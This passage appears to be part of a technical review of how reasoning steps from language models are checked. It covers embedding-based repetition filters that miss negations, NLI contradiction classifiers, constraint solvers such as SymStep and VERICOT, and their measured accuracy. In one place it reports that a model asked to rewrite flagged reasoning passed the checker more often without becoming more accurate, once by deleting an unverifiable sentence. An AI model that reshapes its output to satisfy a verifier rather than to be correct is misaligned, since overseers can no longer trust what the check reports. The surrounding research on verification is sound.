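*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* gives a similar example from US federal regulations. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence gave a similarity of 0.96 with the original, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The harmless edit adds two words and the negation adds one, so the scores follow the size of the edit.

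### Separating wording from meaning

In a test set of natural reversals and restatements, wording and meaning change together, so the results can't show which of them an encoder responds to. Frias therefore built a balanced set with four kinds of pair. This invented example uses the original sentence "Deny the drug to anyone with chest pain":

| | Close wording | Distant wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "Refuse the drug to anyone with chest pain." | "Patients whose chest hurts must not receive this medicine." |
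| Opposite meaning | "Give the drug to anyone with chest pain." | "Patients whose chest hurts should receive this medicine." |

Suppose a score counted only shared words. A natural test set mostly contains closely worded reversals and differently worded restatements, so the score would rank every reversal above every restatement. Its ROC-AUC for ranking same-meaning pairs above opposite-meaning pairs would be 0. If the restatements were closely worded and the reversals were not, its ROC-AUC would be 1. Comparing only pairs with similar word overlap would give about 0.5, which is the right result for a score that ignores meaning.

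The balanced set has 10 original sentences for each of two tasks, which makes 80 pairs. One task is to decide whether two hypotheses are distinct, and the other is to decide whether a constraint survives a rewrite. Frias scored the pairs with nine configurations of seven encoders:

| Comparison | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Distantly worded restatements against closely worded reversals | 0.000 in 13 of 18 tests, at most 0.040 in the others |
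| Same against opposite meaning, with similar wording | 0.440 to 0.815 |
| Close against distant wording, with the same relation in meaning | 0.975 to 1.000 |

The encoders detected differences in wording almost perfectly. Their ability to detect reversals varied widely, and the configuration used in a deployed system was near chance on both tasks. The two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, separated reversals from paraphrases with an ROC-AUC of 0.79 to 0.90 when both shared about 72% of their words with the original. Embeddings can therefore carry information about negation, even though differences in wording usually outweigh it.

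Word overlap also briefly misled Frias. With overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more than restatements did in 29 of 36 comparisons. Without that control, reversals had seemed to move it less in all 180 comparisons, but they shared far more words with the originals.

These results come from a single author and only 10 sentence pairs of each kind per task, which one annotator labelled. Most confidence intervals for individual comparisons include chance, and even the best result, 0.900, has an interval from 0.73 to 1.00. One language model generated the sentences, which are short instructions about software or medicine. Reasoning steps also contain suppositions and references to earlier results, so their scores could be quite different. The effect of wording is much better established than the exact figures for any encoder.

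### Thresholds in existing software

A program that accepts or rejects text needs a threshold as well as a good ranking. Frias took five thresholds between 0.30 and 0.95 from existing software and published recommendations, and applied each to all nine configurations on both tasks. Frias measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on same-meaning pairs and the accuracy on opposite-meaning pairs, so guessing gives 0.5. Across the 90 combinations, the median was 0.525 and the highest was 0.700.

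The audit also tested a deployed guard that raises an alarm when a rewritten instruction's cosine similarity to the original falls below 0.60. It raised no alarm on any of the 56 edits that changed the meaning or the 15 faithful rewrites, because every text in the test scored above 0.83. The stronger evidence against the guard is that no threshold gave it a balanced accuracy above 0.58, even when Frias chose the threshold using the test data.

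The guard did even worse on weakened requirements and changed quantities than on negation. For negated instructions, its score had an ROC-AUC of 0.433 on one set of edits and 0.442 on another. The figures were 0.000 and 0.125 for edits that weakened "must" to "should", and 0.160 and 0.067 for changed quantities and units. A reasoning chain can depend on equally small differences, such as whether a key "must" or "might" be in the drawer.

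The closest match to a repetition filter is a component of LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models. It treats a document as redundant if its similarity to another is above 0.95. Even at this strict threshold, it dropped one of two conflicting documents as a duplicate between 20% and 90% of the time. None of the four software test suites that Frias examined included two texts with shared wording and opposite meanings, so the tests could not have revealed the problem.

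### Repairs that failed on separately written text

Frias tried three repairs on the guard's task, using the project's set of edits and a second set written in a separate session without access to the first set or the code.

Switching to mxbai, one of the two strongest encoders, gave results slightly below chance on both sets. The second repair combined cosine similarity with word overlap to account for changes in wording. It scored 0.750 on the project's own edits but 0.533 on the separately written ones. The relationship between wording and meaning differed between the sets. Faithful rewrites had overlaps of 0.11 to 0.50 in the first set and 0.06 to 0.79 in the second, so the same rule didn't suit both.

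The third repair replaced cosine similarity with an NLI classifier, which had a ROC-AUC of 0.831 on the project's own edits and 0.533 on the separately written ones. The second figure is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.71, and it also covers edits that do not contradict the original, such as deleted constraints and weakened requirements. The loop's contradiction check depends on the same kind of classifier, so this result is a good reason to test such a check on text that its designers didn't write. It doesn't show that a classifier would miss the change from "withhold" to "administer".

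### Other measurements of negation

In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used a larger set of everyday sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program negated the first sentence of each pair, and Cao checked whether the encoders placed the negation or the second sentence closer to the original first sentence. The second sentence was closer in 77% of pairs rated nearly equivalent, but the negation was closer in 52% of pairs rated roughly equivalent.

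This result is much better for embeddings than the ROC-AUC of zero on natural reversals, probably partly because Cao's paraphrases often share words with the original, as in "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". Even here, eight of nine encoders scored the negated sentence higher than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally.

Training an encoder to detect such changes can make it worse at other tasks. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, trained four encoders with and without sentence pairs that differ by a negation, a spatial relation or a swap of roles, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". The extra pairs lowered the similarity between sentences and their negations, but the improvement for swapped roles was less clear. The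 encoders also became worse at finding relevant documents, by 8% to 9% for three of them and 40% for the fourth.

This loss may be acceptable in a repetition filter, which doesn't search for documents. But the filter still has to detect reworded repeats, and Ralev and colleagues didn't test that on reasoning steps. They also argue that any fixed cosine threshold must sometimes accept a sentence with a changed meaning or reject a true paraphrase. Their argument is informal and assumes that the encoder places texts on the same topic close together, which most encoders do.

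### Corrections rejected as duplicates

Suppose a trial may not give its study drug to anyone who reports chest tightness, and Dana says her chest felt tight on Monday. The model still writes "Dana is eligible for the study drug." The contradiction check does not detect the conflict with the problem, so the step becomes part of the chain. The table shows three possible next steps, with thresholds of 0.90 for similarity and 0.80 for contradiction. The overlaps are calculated from the sentences, but the other scores are invented.

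| Candidate | Word overlap with the accepted step | Cosine similarity | Contradiction probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Dana is not eligible for the study drug." | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | Reject: repetition and contradiction |
| "Her tight chest rules her out of treatment." | 0 | 0.74 | 0.88 | Reject: contradiction |
| "Nothing prevents this participant from receiving treatment." | 0 | 0.72 | 0.10 | Accept |

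Only a step that repeats the mistake in different words passes both checks. A reworded correction can pass the repetition filter, but the contradiction check still rejects it, as in the bakery chain. A better contradiction classifier would make this worse if it recognized more corrections as conflicts but still missed the original error.

Changing the similarity threshold can't solve the problem, because any threshold low enough to reject the reworded repeat at 0.72 also rejects the correction at 0.96. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) makes a similar point about semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. If a wrong match scores at least as high as a right one, every threshold that admits the right match also admits the wrong one.

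Rejecting a reversal is sometimes correct. If Dana had no symptoms and the accepted step was true, the filter would be right to reject "Dana is not eligible", even though that step is not a repeat. If the older step is correct in 80% of such conflicts, rejecting the newer one removes four false reversals for every true correction. The filter therefore helps when early steps are reliable, but does the most damage when early steps are wrong and later ones would correct them.

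### The order of the filters

The loop rejects a candidate if either score is above its threshold, so the order of the filters doesn't change which steps survive. It changes what the program learns from a rejection. If the repetition filter runs first and the program skips the classifier for apparent repeats, it records Dana's correction as a duplicate and never learns that two steps conflict. Using both scores gives more information:

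| Cosine similarity | Contradiction probability | Likely relation between the steps | A more careful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | A repeat, or a similar step about something else | Check whether the step adds a new result |
| High | High | A reversal of the earlier step | Recheck both steps |
| Low | High | A conflict in different words | Recheck both steps |
| Low | Low | A new step, or a repeat in fresh words | Accept |

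High scores on both checks suggest that the steps describe the same thing and disagree about it. The program could then delete the older step and sample it again, or use a stronger verifier to choose between them, instead of treating the newer step as a duplicate. Checking for this takes little extra computation because, for an apparent repeat, the program needs to run the classifier only on the new step and the accepted step closest to it. In the bakery example, this would add only one classifier run compared with skipping the classifier for repeats. No published experiment appears to have tested this rule in a reasoning loop.

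Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, tested a similar combination of scores in a cache. Their example of a serious mistake is confusing "How do I pause my subscription" with "How do I cancel my subscription", which are similar questions with different answers. The cache reuses an answer without further checks if the similarity is at least 0.97, and ignores the match if it is below a lower threshold. A verifier decides whether to reuse the answer when the similarity falls between these values.

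With a perfect verifier, the cache could answer 20 to 28 percentage points more requests at the same error rate. An off-the-shelf verifier gained only 0.9 to 3.1 points on one dataset and did worse than a fixed threshold on another. After training on examples from each dataset, the verifier beat the fixed threshold at all 18 settings tested. Most of the possible gain therefore depended on the verifier's quality. A repetition filter should also check steps that score above 0.97, since the negated regulation scored 0.98.

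Word-based rules can catch some of the differences that embeddings miss. When removing repetitive examples from training data, *Reasoning-Table* (2025) lowers the similarity score of two sentences if they differ in certainty, such as "might" and "must", or if only one is a question. *CoTJudger* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether one step repeats another, and instructs it that a step with a new intermediate result is probably not redundant. That criterion would keep Dana's correction from being judged redundant, if the model applied it properly.

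### Why no single threshold suits every step

Repetition is hard to detect partly because the best threshold depends on how much the wording has changed. When Frias chose the best threshold separately for pairs with similar wording and pairs with different wording, the two thresholds differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median difference of 0.264. Using one threshold for both lowered balanced accuracy by 0.05 to 0.15. A designer could set a different threshold for each level of word overlap, but the failed repair shows that such a rule may not work on another writer's sentences.

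Thresholds also depend on the encoder, as the proof-search experiments with SimCSE and GPT-3 embeddings showed. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports an even wider gap for random pairs of user queries, which had an average similarity of about 0 with the MiniLM encoder and 0.69 to 0.76 with gte-base. The researchers had to raise their threshold from 0.55 to 0.85 when they changed encoders.

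Min and colleagues measured similarity between actual reasoning steps, using an encoder they trained to help stop redundant reasoning. Redundant pairs had an average similarity of 0.333 and new ones 0.184, and they set the threshold at 0.35. A threshold of 0.9 would probably flag almost nothing with this encoder. Across two models, the trained encoder saved 28% of tokens and raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Without this training, the same encoder saved about 42%, but accuracy fell by 3.1 points at a threshold of 0.42 and 3.7 at 0.50.

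Even with the trained encoder, small changes in the threshold affected the results. For one model, a threshold of 0.35 raised accuracy by 2.2 points. A threshold of 0.30 removed the gain, and 0.40 lowered accuracy by 0.7 points while saving about half as many tokens. Chance may explain some of these small differences in accuracy, but they give no reason to expect a wide range of safe thresholds.

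The number of earlier steps in the comparison also matters. Min and colleagues found the gain of 1.3 points when they compared each step only with the one before it, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points when they compared it with every earlier step. They suggest that a useful step can resemble a much older one by accident. Their program stops the chain instead of rewriting a step, so the effect may differ in size in the loop, but the false matches would still occur.

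*Reconsidering Overthinking* (2025) notes that consecutive parts of a reasoning chain must share context to remain coherent, and that very low similarity may indicate an abrupt jump. A strict repetition filter could therefore favour a step that changes the subject over one that continues the argument.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) measured repetition in about 84,000 chains. They used the same highest-similarity formula as a repetition filter, with MiniLM and a threshold of 0.85. To check the threshold, they read 100 chains from each of three datasets and ranked the models by how repetitive their chains seemed. The formula's rankings agreed best with theirs at thresholds between 0.7 and 0.85.

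This supports using the formula to compare models. But a model can rank correctly as repetitive even if many of the flagged steps are corrections or necessary calculations. To choose a threshold for a live filter, a designer would need labelled pairs of steps from the model and type of problem the filter will be used on. As Frias advises, the pairs should include reversals that keep most of the wording and repeats that change nearly all of it, and someone other than the filter's designer should write some of them.

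## Checking steps for contradiction: a trained classifier and a constraint solver

The contradiction check in the filter-and-regenerate loop uses an NLI classifier, which has learned from examples what conflicting sentences tend to look like. A constraint solver instead takes statements in a formal notation and calculates whether they can all be true together. Researchers have tried both approaches on models that are still working through a problem. *Deductive Beam Search* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trained a classifier to rank candidate steps. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had a model write each deduction in a fixed format and used a program to reject any deduction that contradicted those already accepted. A classifier can read ordinary prose but makes many mistakes. Exact checking makes far fewer, but it needs statements in its own notation and accepts a false statement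 if it doesn't conflict with the others.

### Training a classifier to rank steps

Zhu and colleagues wanted to detect whether a step follows from the problem and the steps before it. This task is close to NLI, so they started from DeBERTa-v3-large, a small language model that does well on NLI tests, and added an output layer that produces a single score. The model reads the problem, all the earlier steps and the new step together, so it needs only one run per candidate step.

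Training requires examples of bad steps, which take a lot of work to label by hand. The researchers made their own by corrupting correct solutions to arithmetic problems. One problem asks how much money Randy had at first if he spent $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream. The correct next step is that he had 5 × 4 = 20 dollars left after lunch.

| Type of bad step | How the program makes it | Example |
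|---|---|---|
| Grounding error | Change a number in the calculation | Randy has 10 × 4 = 40 dollars left after lunch |
| Logic error | Use a later step from the same solution | Randy had 20 + 10 = 30 dollars at first |
| Irrelevant step | Use a step from another problem | He eats 65 black cookies from the jar |

The step given as an example of a logic error is true, because $30 is the right answer. It is a bad next step only because nothing before it establishes the 20. The classifier therefore learns to check whether the context supports a step, which is a stricter test than checking that the context doesn't contradict it.

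Zhu and colleagues trained the classifier with margin ranking, which rewards it for scoring the correct step well above each bad one. If s is the score of the correct step, s′ the score of a bad step and m the desired margin, the standard penalty is

max(0, m − (s − s′))

With m = 0.3, scores of 0.8 and 0.7 give a penalty of 0.2, while scores of 0.8 and 0.4 give none. The total penalty is a weighted sum over the three types of bad step. This training teaches the classifier to rank candidates for the same position, which is what a search needs. It doesn't establish a score below which a step is wrong, so a filter built on the same classifier would still need a threshold.

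Artificial errors are less varied than the ones models make, so a second stage of training used steps written by a model. Llama2-7b wrote ten candidate steps for each context, and the classifier scored them. The candidate with the sharpest drop in score replaced the grounding error in the training data. The procedure used no human labels, so some of the steps treated as errors may have been correct but unusually worded.

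### How the scores guide the search

At each step, the language model samples ten continuations of each of five partial chains, and the program keeps the five highest-scoring of the resulting 50. A chain's score is the product of its step scores, so one very low step score usually eliminates it.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to find how far he runs in a week. Without the classifier, Llama2-7b wrote that he runs 3 × 7 = 21 sprints. The classifier scored that step 0.0102 and the next one 0.4963, a product of about 0.005. The search selected a chain that reached the correct answer of 540 metres. Its steps scored 0.8270, 0.9643, 0.9983 and 0.9463, a product of about 0.75.

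The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems. The last two columns take a majority vote among several chains.

| Model | Single chain | Single chain with Deductive Beam Search | Vote | Vote with Deductive Beam Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 22.0% | 31.2% | 28.1% | 32.1% |
| Llama2-13b | 35.6% | 43.2% | 42.0% | 45.2% |
| Llama2-70b | 41.7% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 67.6% |
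| ChatGPT | 68.8% | 75.9% | 81.3% | 83.5% |

Across four models and eight tasks, the search raised single-chain accuracy in 28 of 32 combinations and lowered it in three. Five of the tasks were sets of arithmetic problems, two were sets of commonsense questions, and one involved tracking a coin through a series of flips. For the two strongest models, though, an ordinary vote was more accurate on GSM8K than a single chain guided by the classifier. Adding the classifier to the vote raised accuracy by only two or three points.

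Beam size also matters less than expected. With Llama2-7b, keeping one chain instead of five still gave 29.3% accuracy on GSM8K and used about a third as many tokens. This version is close to the filter-and-regenerate loop because it draws ten candidates for the next step and keeps one. Most of the gain therefore came from choosing a good candidate at each step.

The researchers separately tested the classifier on 500 correct steps, each mixed with nine steps that Llama2-7b wrote for the same context. It ranked the correct step first 41% of the time and in the top five 86% of the time, compared with 32% and 67% for ChatGPT. Random ranking would give 10% and 50%. Some of the nine alternatives may also have been correct, so the classifier's true performance could be better. Even so, a classifier that is useful for narrowing ten candidates to five can still judge individual steps poorly.

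### Checking relevance, arithmetic and consistency separately

A classifier that gives one overall score doesn't show how much of its benefit comes from detecting contradictions. Vacareanu, Pratik and colleagues (2024), in *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting*, tested separate verifiers for different kinds of fault. They used Falcon-40B-Instruct both to write the solutions and to check them:

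- The relevance verifier asks whether a step helps to solve the problem.
- The arithmetic verifier extracts each calculation and has a program compute it. The researchers used it only on mathematics.
- The consistency verifier asks whether a step contradicts an earlier one. In their example, a step says that Mr. Benson received a discount of $3 after an earlier step had established that it was $4.

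A fourth score measured how predictable the model found the text of each step. For each problem, the researchers sampled 40 complete chains and selected the one with the best score. This table shows the accuracy of the selected chain:

| Dataset | Random chain | Consistency only | Predictability only | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AddSub (arithmetic) | 41.0% | 48.8% | 59.1% | 62.3% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 29.2% | 33.5% | 41.5% | 45.9% |
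| SVAMP (arithmetic) | 38.8% | 45.4% | 53.9% | 56.4% |
| Date understanding | 55.8% | 62.7% | 64.1% | 69.1% |
| CommonsenseQA | 47.9% | 53.0% | 51.4% | 56.8% |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 58.8% | 56.8% | 60.3% | 62.2% |
| StrategyQA (commonsense) | 56.0% | 54.3% | 60.0% | 57.2% |
| Coin flips | 58.7% | 49.2% | 73.4% | 64.0% |
| Joining last letters of words | 15.7% | 20.6% | 41.7% | 41.6% |

Checking only consistency improved accuracy on six datasets and reduced it on three. Predictability, which doesn't involve any logic, did better on eight of the nine. These figures are for the consistency check alone, so they don't measure what it adds to the other scores.

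Eight people then marked errors in a sample of chains. Fewer than 2% of the errors fell outside the three categories of relevance, arithmetic and consistency. The main weakness was in detecting the errors, since the model's own consistency and relevance scores correlated only weakly with the human judgements.

Vacareanu and colleagues chose among finished reasoning chains and didn't regenerate steps. But they found that scoring only the first two steps of each chain beat a random choice on all nine datasets, which is a modestly good sign for checking steps as the model writes them.

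### What pairwise comparison misses

A pairwise NLI check can fail even if its classifier never mislabels a pair, because some errors don't appear in any pair of sentences.

The earlier claims that Anna is taller than Ben, Ben than Cara and Cara than Anna conflict only when all three are combined. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) proves that there are also larger sets whose claims conflict only when all of them are combined. It also describes a ring of true-or-false values, of any length, with a claim about whether each value matches the next. Changing a single claim switches the whole set between consistent and inconsistent. Checking claims in groups of three or four is therefore not enough in general.

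An arithmetic error such as "Half of 50 is 20" in the bakery chain may not conflict with any other sentence, so an NLI classifier would have to do the calculation itself to detect the error. The arithmetic verifier described above instead runs the calculation in a program, which catches the error as long as the verifier extracts the right calculation.

*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses logic problems built from arbitrary symbols and rules such as "H3 → AZ", which lets a model derive AZ from H3. In one chain, a step uses a rule "AZ → SG" that doesn't exist. The step received a perfect 1.00 on a pairwise contradiction score from *ROSCOE*, because the invented rule doesn't contradict the real ones. The correct NLI label is neutral, so even a perfect contradiction check would accept the step.

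A language model can also judge the whole set of statements at once, but it tends to delete too many. He and colleagues gave models about 30 claims, a few of which conflicted, and asked for the largest consistent subset. On one dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept only 62% of the claims it should have kept. The researchers then asked the model only whether a given group was consistent, and had a program split the groups until it found a minimal conflicting group. This raised the figure to 96%. On another dataset, some models did just as well without the program. Many of the planted conflicts were between only two claims, so the results are better evidence about locating conflicts than about noticing those that involve three.

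### Measured accuracy on reasoning steps

You and colleagues provide some of the most direct measurements of how well these tests find bad steps. Their measure, macro-recall, is the same as balanced accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Test | PRMBench (altered solutions) | DeltaBench (long chains) | ClaimTrees (symbol rules) | Recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
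| Contradiction with another step, pair by pair | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Entailment from all earlier statements | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| ARES, which discounts doubtful earlier steps | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.64 |

The pairwise contradiction test was reasonably good on PRMBench and only slightly better than guessing elsewhere. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, its score on PRMBench fell to 0.46. These results and Frias's failed attempt to replace cosine similarity with an NLI classifier are together a strong reason to test a contradiction check on the intended type of problem before relying on it.

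Capable models can recognize contradictions quite well when a prompt asks for that alone. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), models flagged 75–83% of the conflicts that researchers had inserted into tax problems and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the clean problems. When the researchers removed necessary information instead, the models labelled it as missing at least 95% of the time and as a contradiction at most 4.7% of the time. A precise contradiction label therefore catches very few gaps, which need their own label.

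Models can overlook the same kind of conflict while solving a problem. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested small open models on chains of logical premises that included a contradictory one. The five models with ordinary instruction training never detected it, because they followed the valid-looking chain to its end. Models trained to reason did better but still missed many contradictions. Each result comes from only about 20 problems, but the contrast supports having a separate model call or program do the check.

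### Rejecting contradictions or requiring entailment

Let K be the problem and the accepted steps, and let F be a new step. A contradiction check rejects F if K entails that F is false, whereas an entailment check rejects F unless K entails that F is true. If K entails neither, the contradiction check accepts F and the entailment check rejects it.

This undecided group includes many hallucinated steps, such as the invented symbol rule and the two returned library books, but also many useful ones. "A dozen is 12" is common knowledge that the problem may not state, and "Let x be the number of rolls" introduces a name and contains no claim that K could entail. A strict entailment check would reject both steps.

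Requiring entailment also makes a repetition filter more important. Any accepted step entails an exact copy of itself, so the safest way for a model to pass an entailment check is to repeat an accepted step. Even a repeated step can fail the check, though. When *Math Natural Language Inference* asked a language model whether mathematical statements entail themselves, the model sometimes answered that two identical statements had "no logical inference or contradiction between them".

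Once accepted, a false step also still counts as support for later steps. In the chain with the invented rule, the next step uses a real rule to derive C6 from SG. An ordinary entailment check gave this step a score of 1.00 because SG was already in the chain, even though SG was unfounded.

ARES, the method that You and colleagues propose, reduces this problem by not taking earlier steps for granted. It builds many versions of the premises, including each earlier step with a probability equal to that step's own entailment score. The score of step k is the average over N versions:

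τₖ = (1/N) × the sum of E(Pᵢ, step k), for i = 1 to N

Here Pᵢ is one version of the premises and E is the probability that Pᵢ entails the step. If the invented rule had a score of 0.1, SG would appear in about a tenth of the versions, and the step that depends on it would also score about 0.1. In the actual example, both scored 0.

For a ten-step chain, keeping the error of every score below 0.1 with high probability takes 265 versions per step. Many versions are identical, so the program can reuse earlier results, and using only 17 versions made little difference to the findings. How much ARES helps depends heavily on the problems. It was far ahead on the artificial chains, which the researchers built so that errors carried forward, but only slightly ahead of ordinary entailment on PRMBench and DeltaBench.

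Another option is to check each new step against only the earlier steps it uses. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) does this by linking each step to its premises, which improved error detection in mathematics. Long chains often produce false alarms because they require so many comparisons, and this method would require fewer.

### Solving a small puzzle with exact constraints

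Usmanova and colleagues avoid classifiers by restricting what the model can write. In logic puzzles, each SymStep deduction names a person, an attribute and a value, and says whether the person has that value. A program called a constraint propagator keeps a grid of the values that remain possible:

1. If the model gives a person a value, the program checks that the value is still possible, then removes it from everyone else.
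2. If the model rules out a value, the program removes it for that person.
3. If a person has only one possible value left, the program fills it in and applies rule 1 again.
4. If a person has no possible value left, the program refuses the deduction and tells the model what went wrong.

Unlike in the filter-and-regenerate loop, the refused deduction and the explanation stay in the model's input.

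In one of the puzzles, Adam, Beth and Chris each have a different job and a different drink. Adam drinks tea, the doctor drinks coffee, Beth is not the engineer, Chris is not the doctor, and Adam is not the teacher. In the researchers' example of a prose solution, a model correctly deduces that Adam is the engineer and Chris is the teacher, then swaps their jobs in its final answer.

SymStep could handle the jobs like this:

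| Deduction | Adam | Beth | Chris |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | doctor, teacher, engineer | doctor, teacher, engineer | doctor, teacher, engineer |
| Adam is not the doctor | teacher, engineer | doctor, teacher, engineer | doctor, teacher, engineer |
| Beth is the doctor | teacher, engineer | doctor | teacher, engineer |
| Adam is not the teacher | engineer | doctor | teacher |

The last deduction leaves only one possible job for Adam, and the program then works out Chris's job by itself. If the model states that Adam is the teacher, the program rejects that statement.

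The order of the deductions matters, however, because the grid starts without any clues. Suppose the model first deduces that Adam is the teacher. The grid doesn't rule this out, so the program accepts it. After the model adds that Beth is the doctor, the program fills in engineer for Chris, which completes the same wrong answer as the prose solution. If the model then uses the last clue to conclude that Adam is not the teacher, the program rejects the correction. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that a made-up deduction can pass if it is consistent with the accepted ones.

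Under the rules above, the program can also miss a conflict among three statements. Someone must be the doctor, so "Adam is not the doctor", "Beth is not the doctor" and "Chris is not the doctor" can't all be true. But each person still has two possible jobs, so the program accepts all three deductions. It reports a contradiction only when the model next assigns someone a job, even if that job is correct. A full constraint solver would detect the conflict at the third deduction.

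### How much the refusals contributed

A second version of SymStep adds a hint after each accepted deduction. The hint names an undecided cell of the grid with the fewest possible values, and lists those values. The table shows results for Claude Haiku, a small model:

| Problems | Direct answer | Ordinary chain | SymStep | SymStep with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles by the researchers (14) | 14% | 0% | 86% | 100% |
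| ZebraLogicBench puzzles (35) | 0% | 0% | 80% | 97% |
| Scheduling puzzles (6) | 0% | 0% | 83% | 67% |
| Law school admission questions (15) | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic word problems (8) | 88% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Financial calculations (6) | 67% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Algebra questions (35) | 86% | 89% | 66% | 89% |

The large improvement on logic puzzles may be partly due to a scoring problem. Ordinary chains scored 0%, which is suspicious because some of these puzzles have only three people and two attributes. The larger Claude Sonnet also scored 0% without SymStep, and Usmanova and colleagues attribute that to a program that could not read its longer answers. They don't report the same fault for Haiku, but its ordinary chains are also longer than direct answers, so a similar problem could have lowered their score. SymStep avoids any such problem by taking its answers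 from the grid.

The researchers also ran six of the puzzles three times with different parts of the system switched on:

| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | 0% |
| Contradiction reports without hints | 72% |
| Hints without contradiction reports | 100% |
| Both | 100% |

Hints alone were enough. Without them, the model often repeated itself but rarely contradicted itself, so the contradiction check had little to reject. Most of the improvement from 0% to 72% must therefore have causes other than the check: the model makes one deduction at a time, the program derives about 60% of the assignments automatically, and the final answer can't be garbled. The hints also sometimes give the model its next deduction, as in the printed sample run, where two hints list only one possible value.

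SymStep is good evidence that keeping exact records helps a model with tightly constrained puzzles, but much weaker evidence that rejecting contradictory steps helps. The model's circling resembles the problem that a repetition filter targets, but telling the model where to look next fixed it. A filter that only rejects repeats would not provide that information.

### Translating prose into logic

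Most reasoning doesn't come as a person, an attribute and a value. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, therefore use a language model to translate each step of a finished chain into a logical formula, which a solver called Z3 then checks:

1. If the model can't translate the step after several attempts, the program labels it untranslatable.
2. If the accepted formulas entail that the step is false, the program labels it a contradiction.
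3. If they entail that the step is true, the program accepts it.
4. Otherwise, the model looks for further premises in the problem, its documents or common knowledge. The program accepts the step if these fill the gap, and labels it ungrounded if they don't.

In one example, Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his father, Bob. A rule grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023" doesn't follow from his birth year by logic alone. The model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Since 2023 − 2005 = 18, the solver can then prove the step.

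Feng and colleagues write that if the step had said "at most 15", the program would report a contradiction. It shouldn't if the only premise is that Charlie is "at most 18", because both statements are true of a 12-year-old. The solver would need another premise, that Charlie is at least 17, to prove the step false. Without it, the step is consistent with the premise but not entailed by it, so whether a check rejects the step depends on whether it looks for contradiction or for entailment.

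The researchers tested the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles, biomedical questions and tax law. The fourth column below is calculated from their other figures.

| Dataset | Chains that passed | Correct answers, passing chains | Correct answers, failing chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | about 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | about 80% |
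| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | about 79% |

Passing the check is a useful sign that the answer is right on logic puzzles, but it means very little on biomedical questions, where failing chains were correct almost as often as passing ones. Not all of those failures are false alarms, because a chain can reach a correct answer through a bad step. But a filter that rejected 85% of tax-law chains would rarely let a model finish.

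When every inference had to follow without the search for extra premises, the share of chains that passed fell sharply, to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Ordinary reasoning leaves so much unstated that strict entailment is practical only if something supplies the missing premises. Here a language model supplies them, and it may hallucinate in doing so.

The three kinds of failure look like this:

- Untranslatable: A tax-law step says that "there might be jurisdictional implications". The notation can express that something is true, but not that it might be.
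- Contradiction: A biomedical chain says that certain channels in cell membranes let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons, a unit of molecular mass. It later concludes that large therapeutic molecules can pass too. The model had supplied the premise that such molecules weigh more than 1,000 daltons.
- Ungrounded: In a puzzle where the mouse eats the tiger, a step adds that no other animal eats anything.

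Ungrounded steps were the most common failure, which again suggests that a contradiction check alone misses much of what goes wrong. The ungrounded example also contradicts the puzzle, which states that the rabbit eats the dog. The program didn't report this contradiction because it translates facts from the problem only when a step seems to need them, and even an exact solver can miss an obvious conflict if it never receives one of the two sentences.

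Feng and colleagues also returned the errors to the model and asked it to rewrite its reasoning. The share of chains that passed rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but answer accuracy changed by less than two points in either direction. Rewriting until a check passes can make reasoning easier to verify without making the conclusion more accurate. In the tax-law example, the model passed by deleting the sentence about jurisdiction.

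### Where exact checking is worth the cost

A full solver can find conflicts among any number of statements. The biomedical contradiction appears only when three are combined: the size limit, the weight of the molecules and the claim that they pass through, so a pairwise classifier could easily miss it. The solver also returns the same result every time and can identify the conflicting statements, which helps a program decide how far back to go.

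A constraint solver doesn't remove the ambiguity of ordinary language. In the bakery chain, "leaves 50" and "leaves 30 rolls" describe different times of day. A solver handles this correctly if the translation uses separate names for the morning and afternoon stock, but reports a false contradiction if it uses one name for both. The translating model therefore has to distinguish the two times, which is what an NLI classifier gets wrong.

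Some steps shouldn't go to a solver. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) first sorts steps by role, such as setting up the problem, planning, calculating or expressing uncertainty. It then selects the steps that make a claim a program can verify and translates them for Z3. A live filter would need similar sorting, or it would reject plans and suppositions because they can't be proved.
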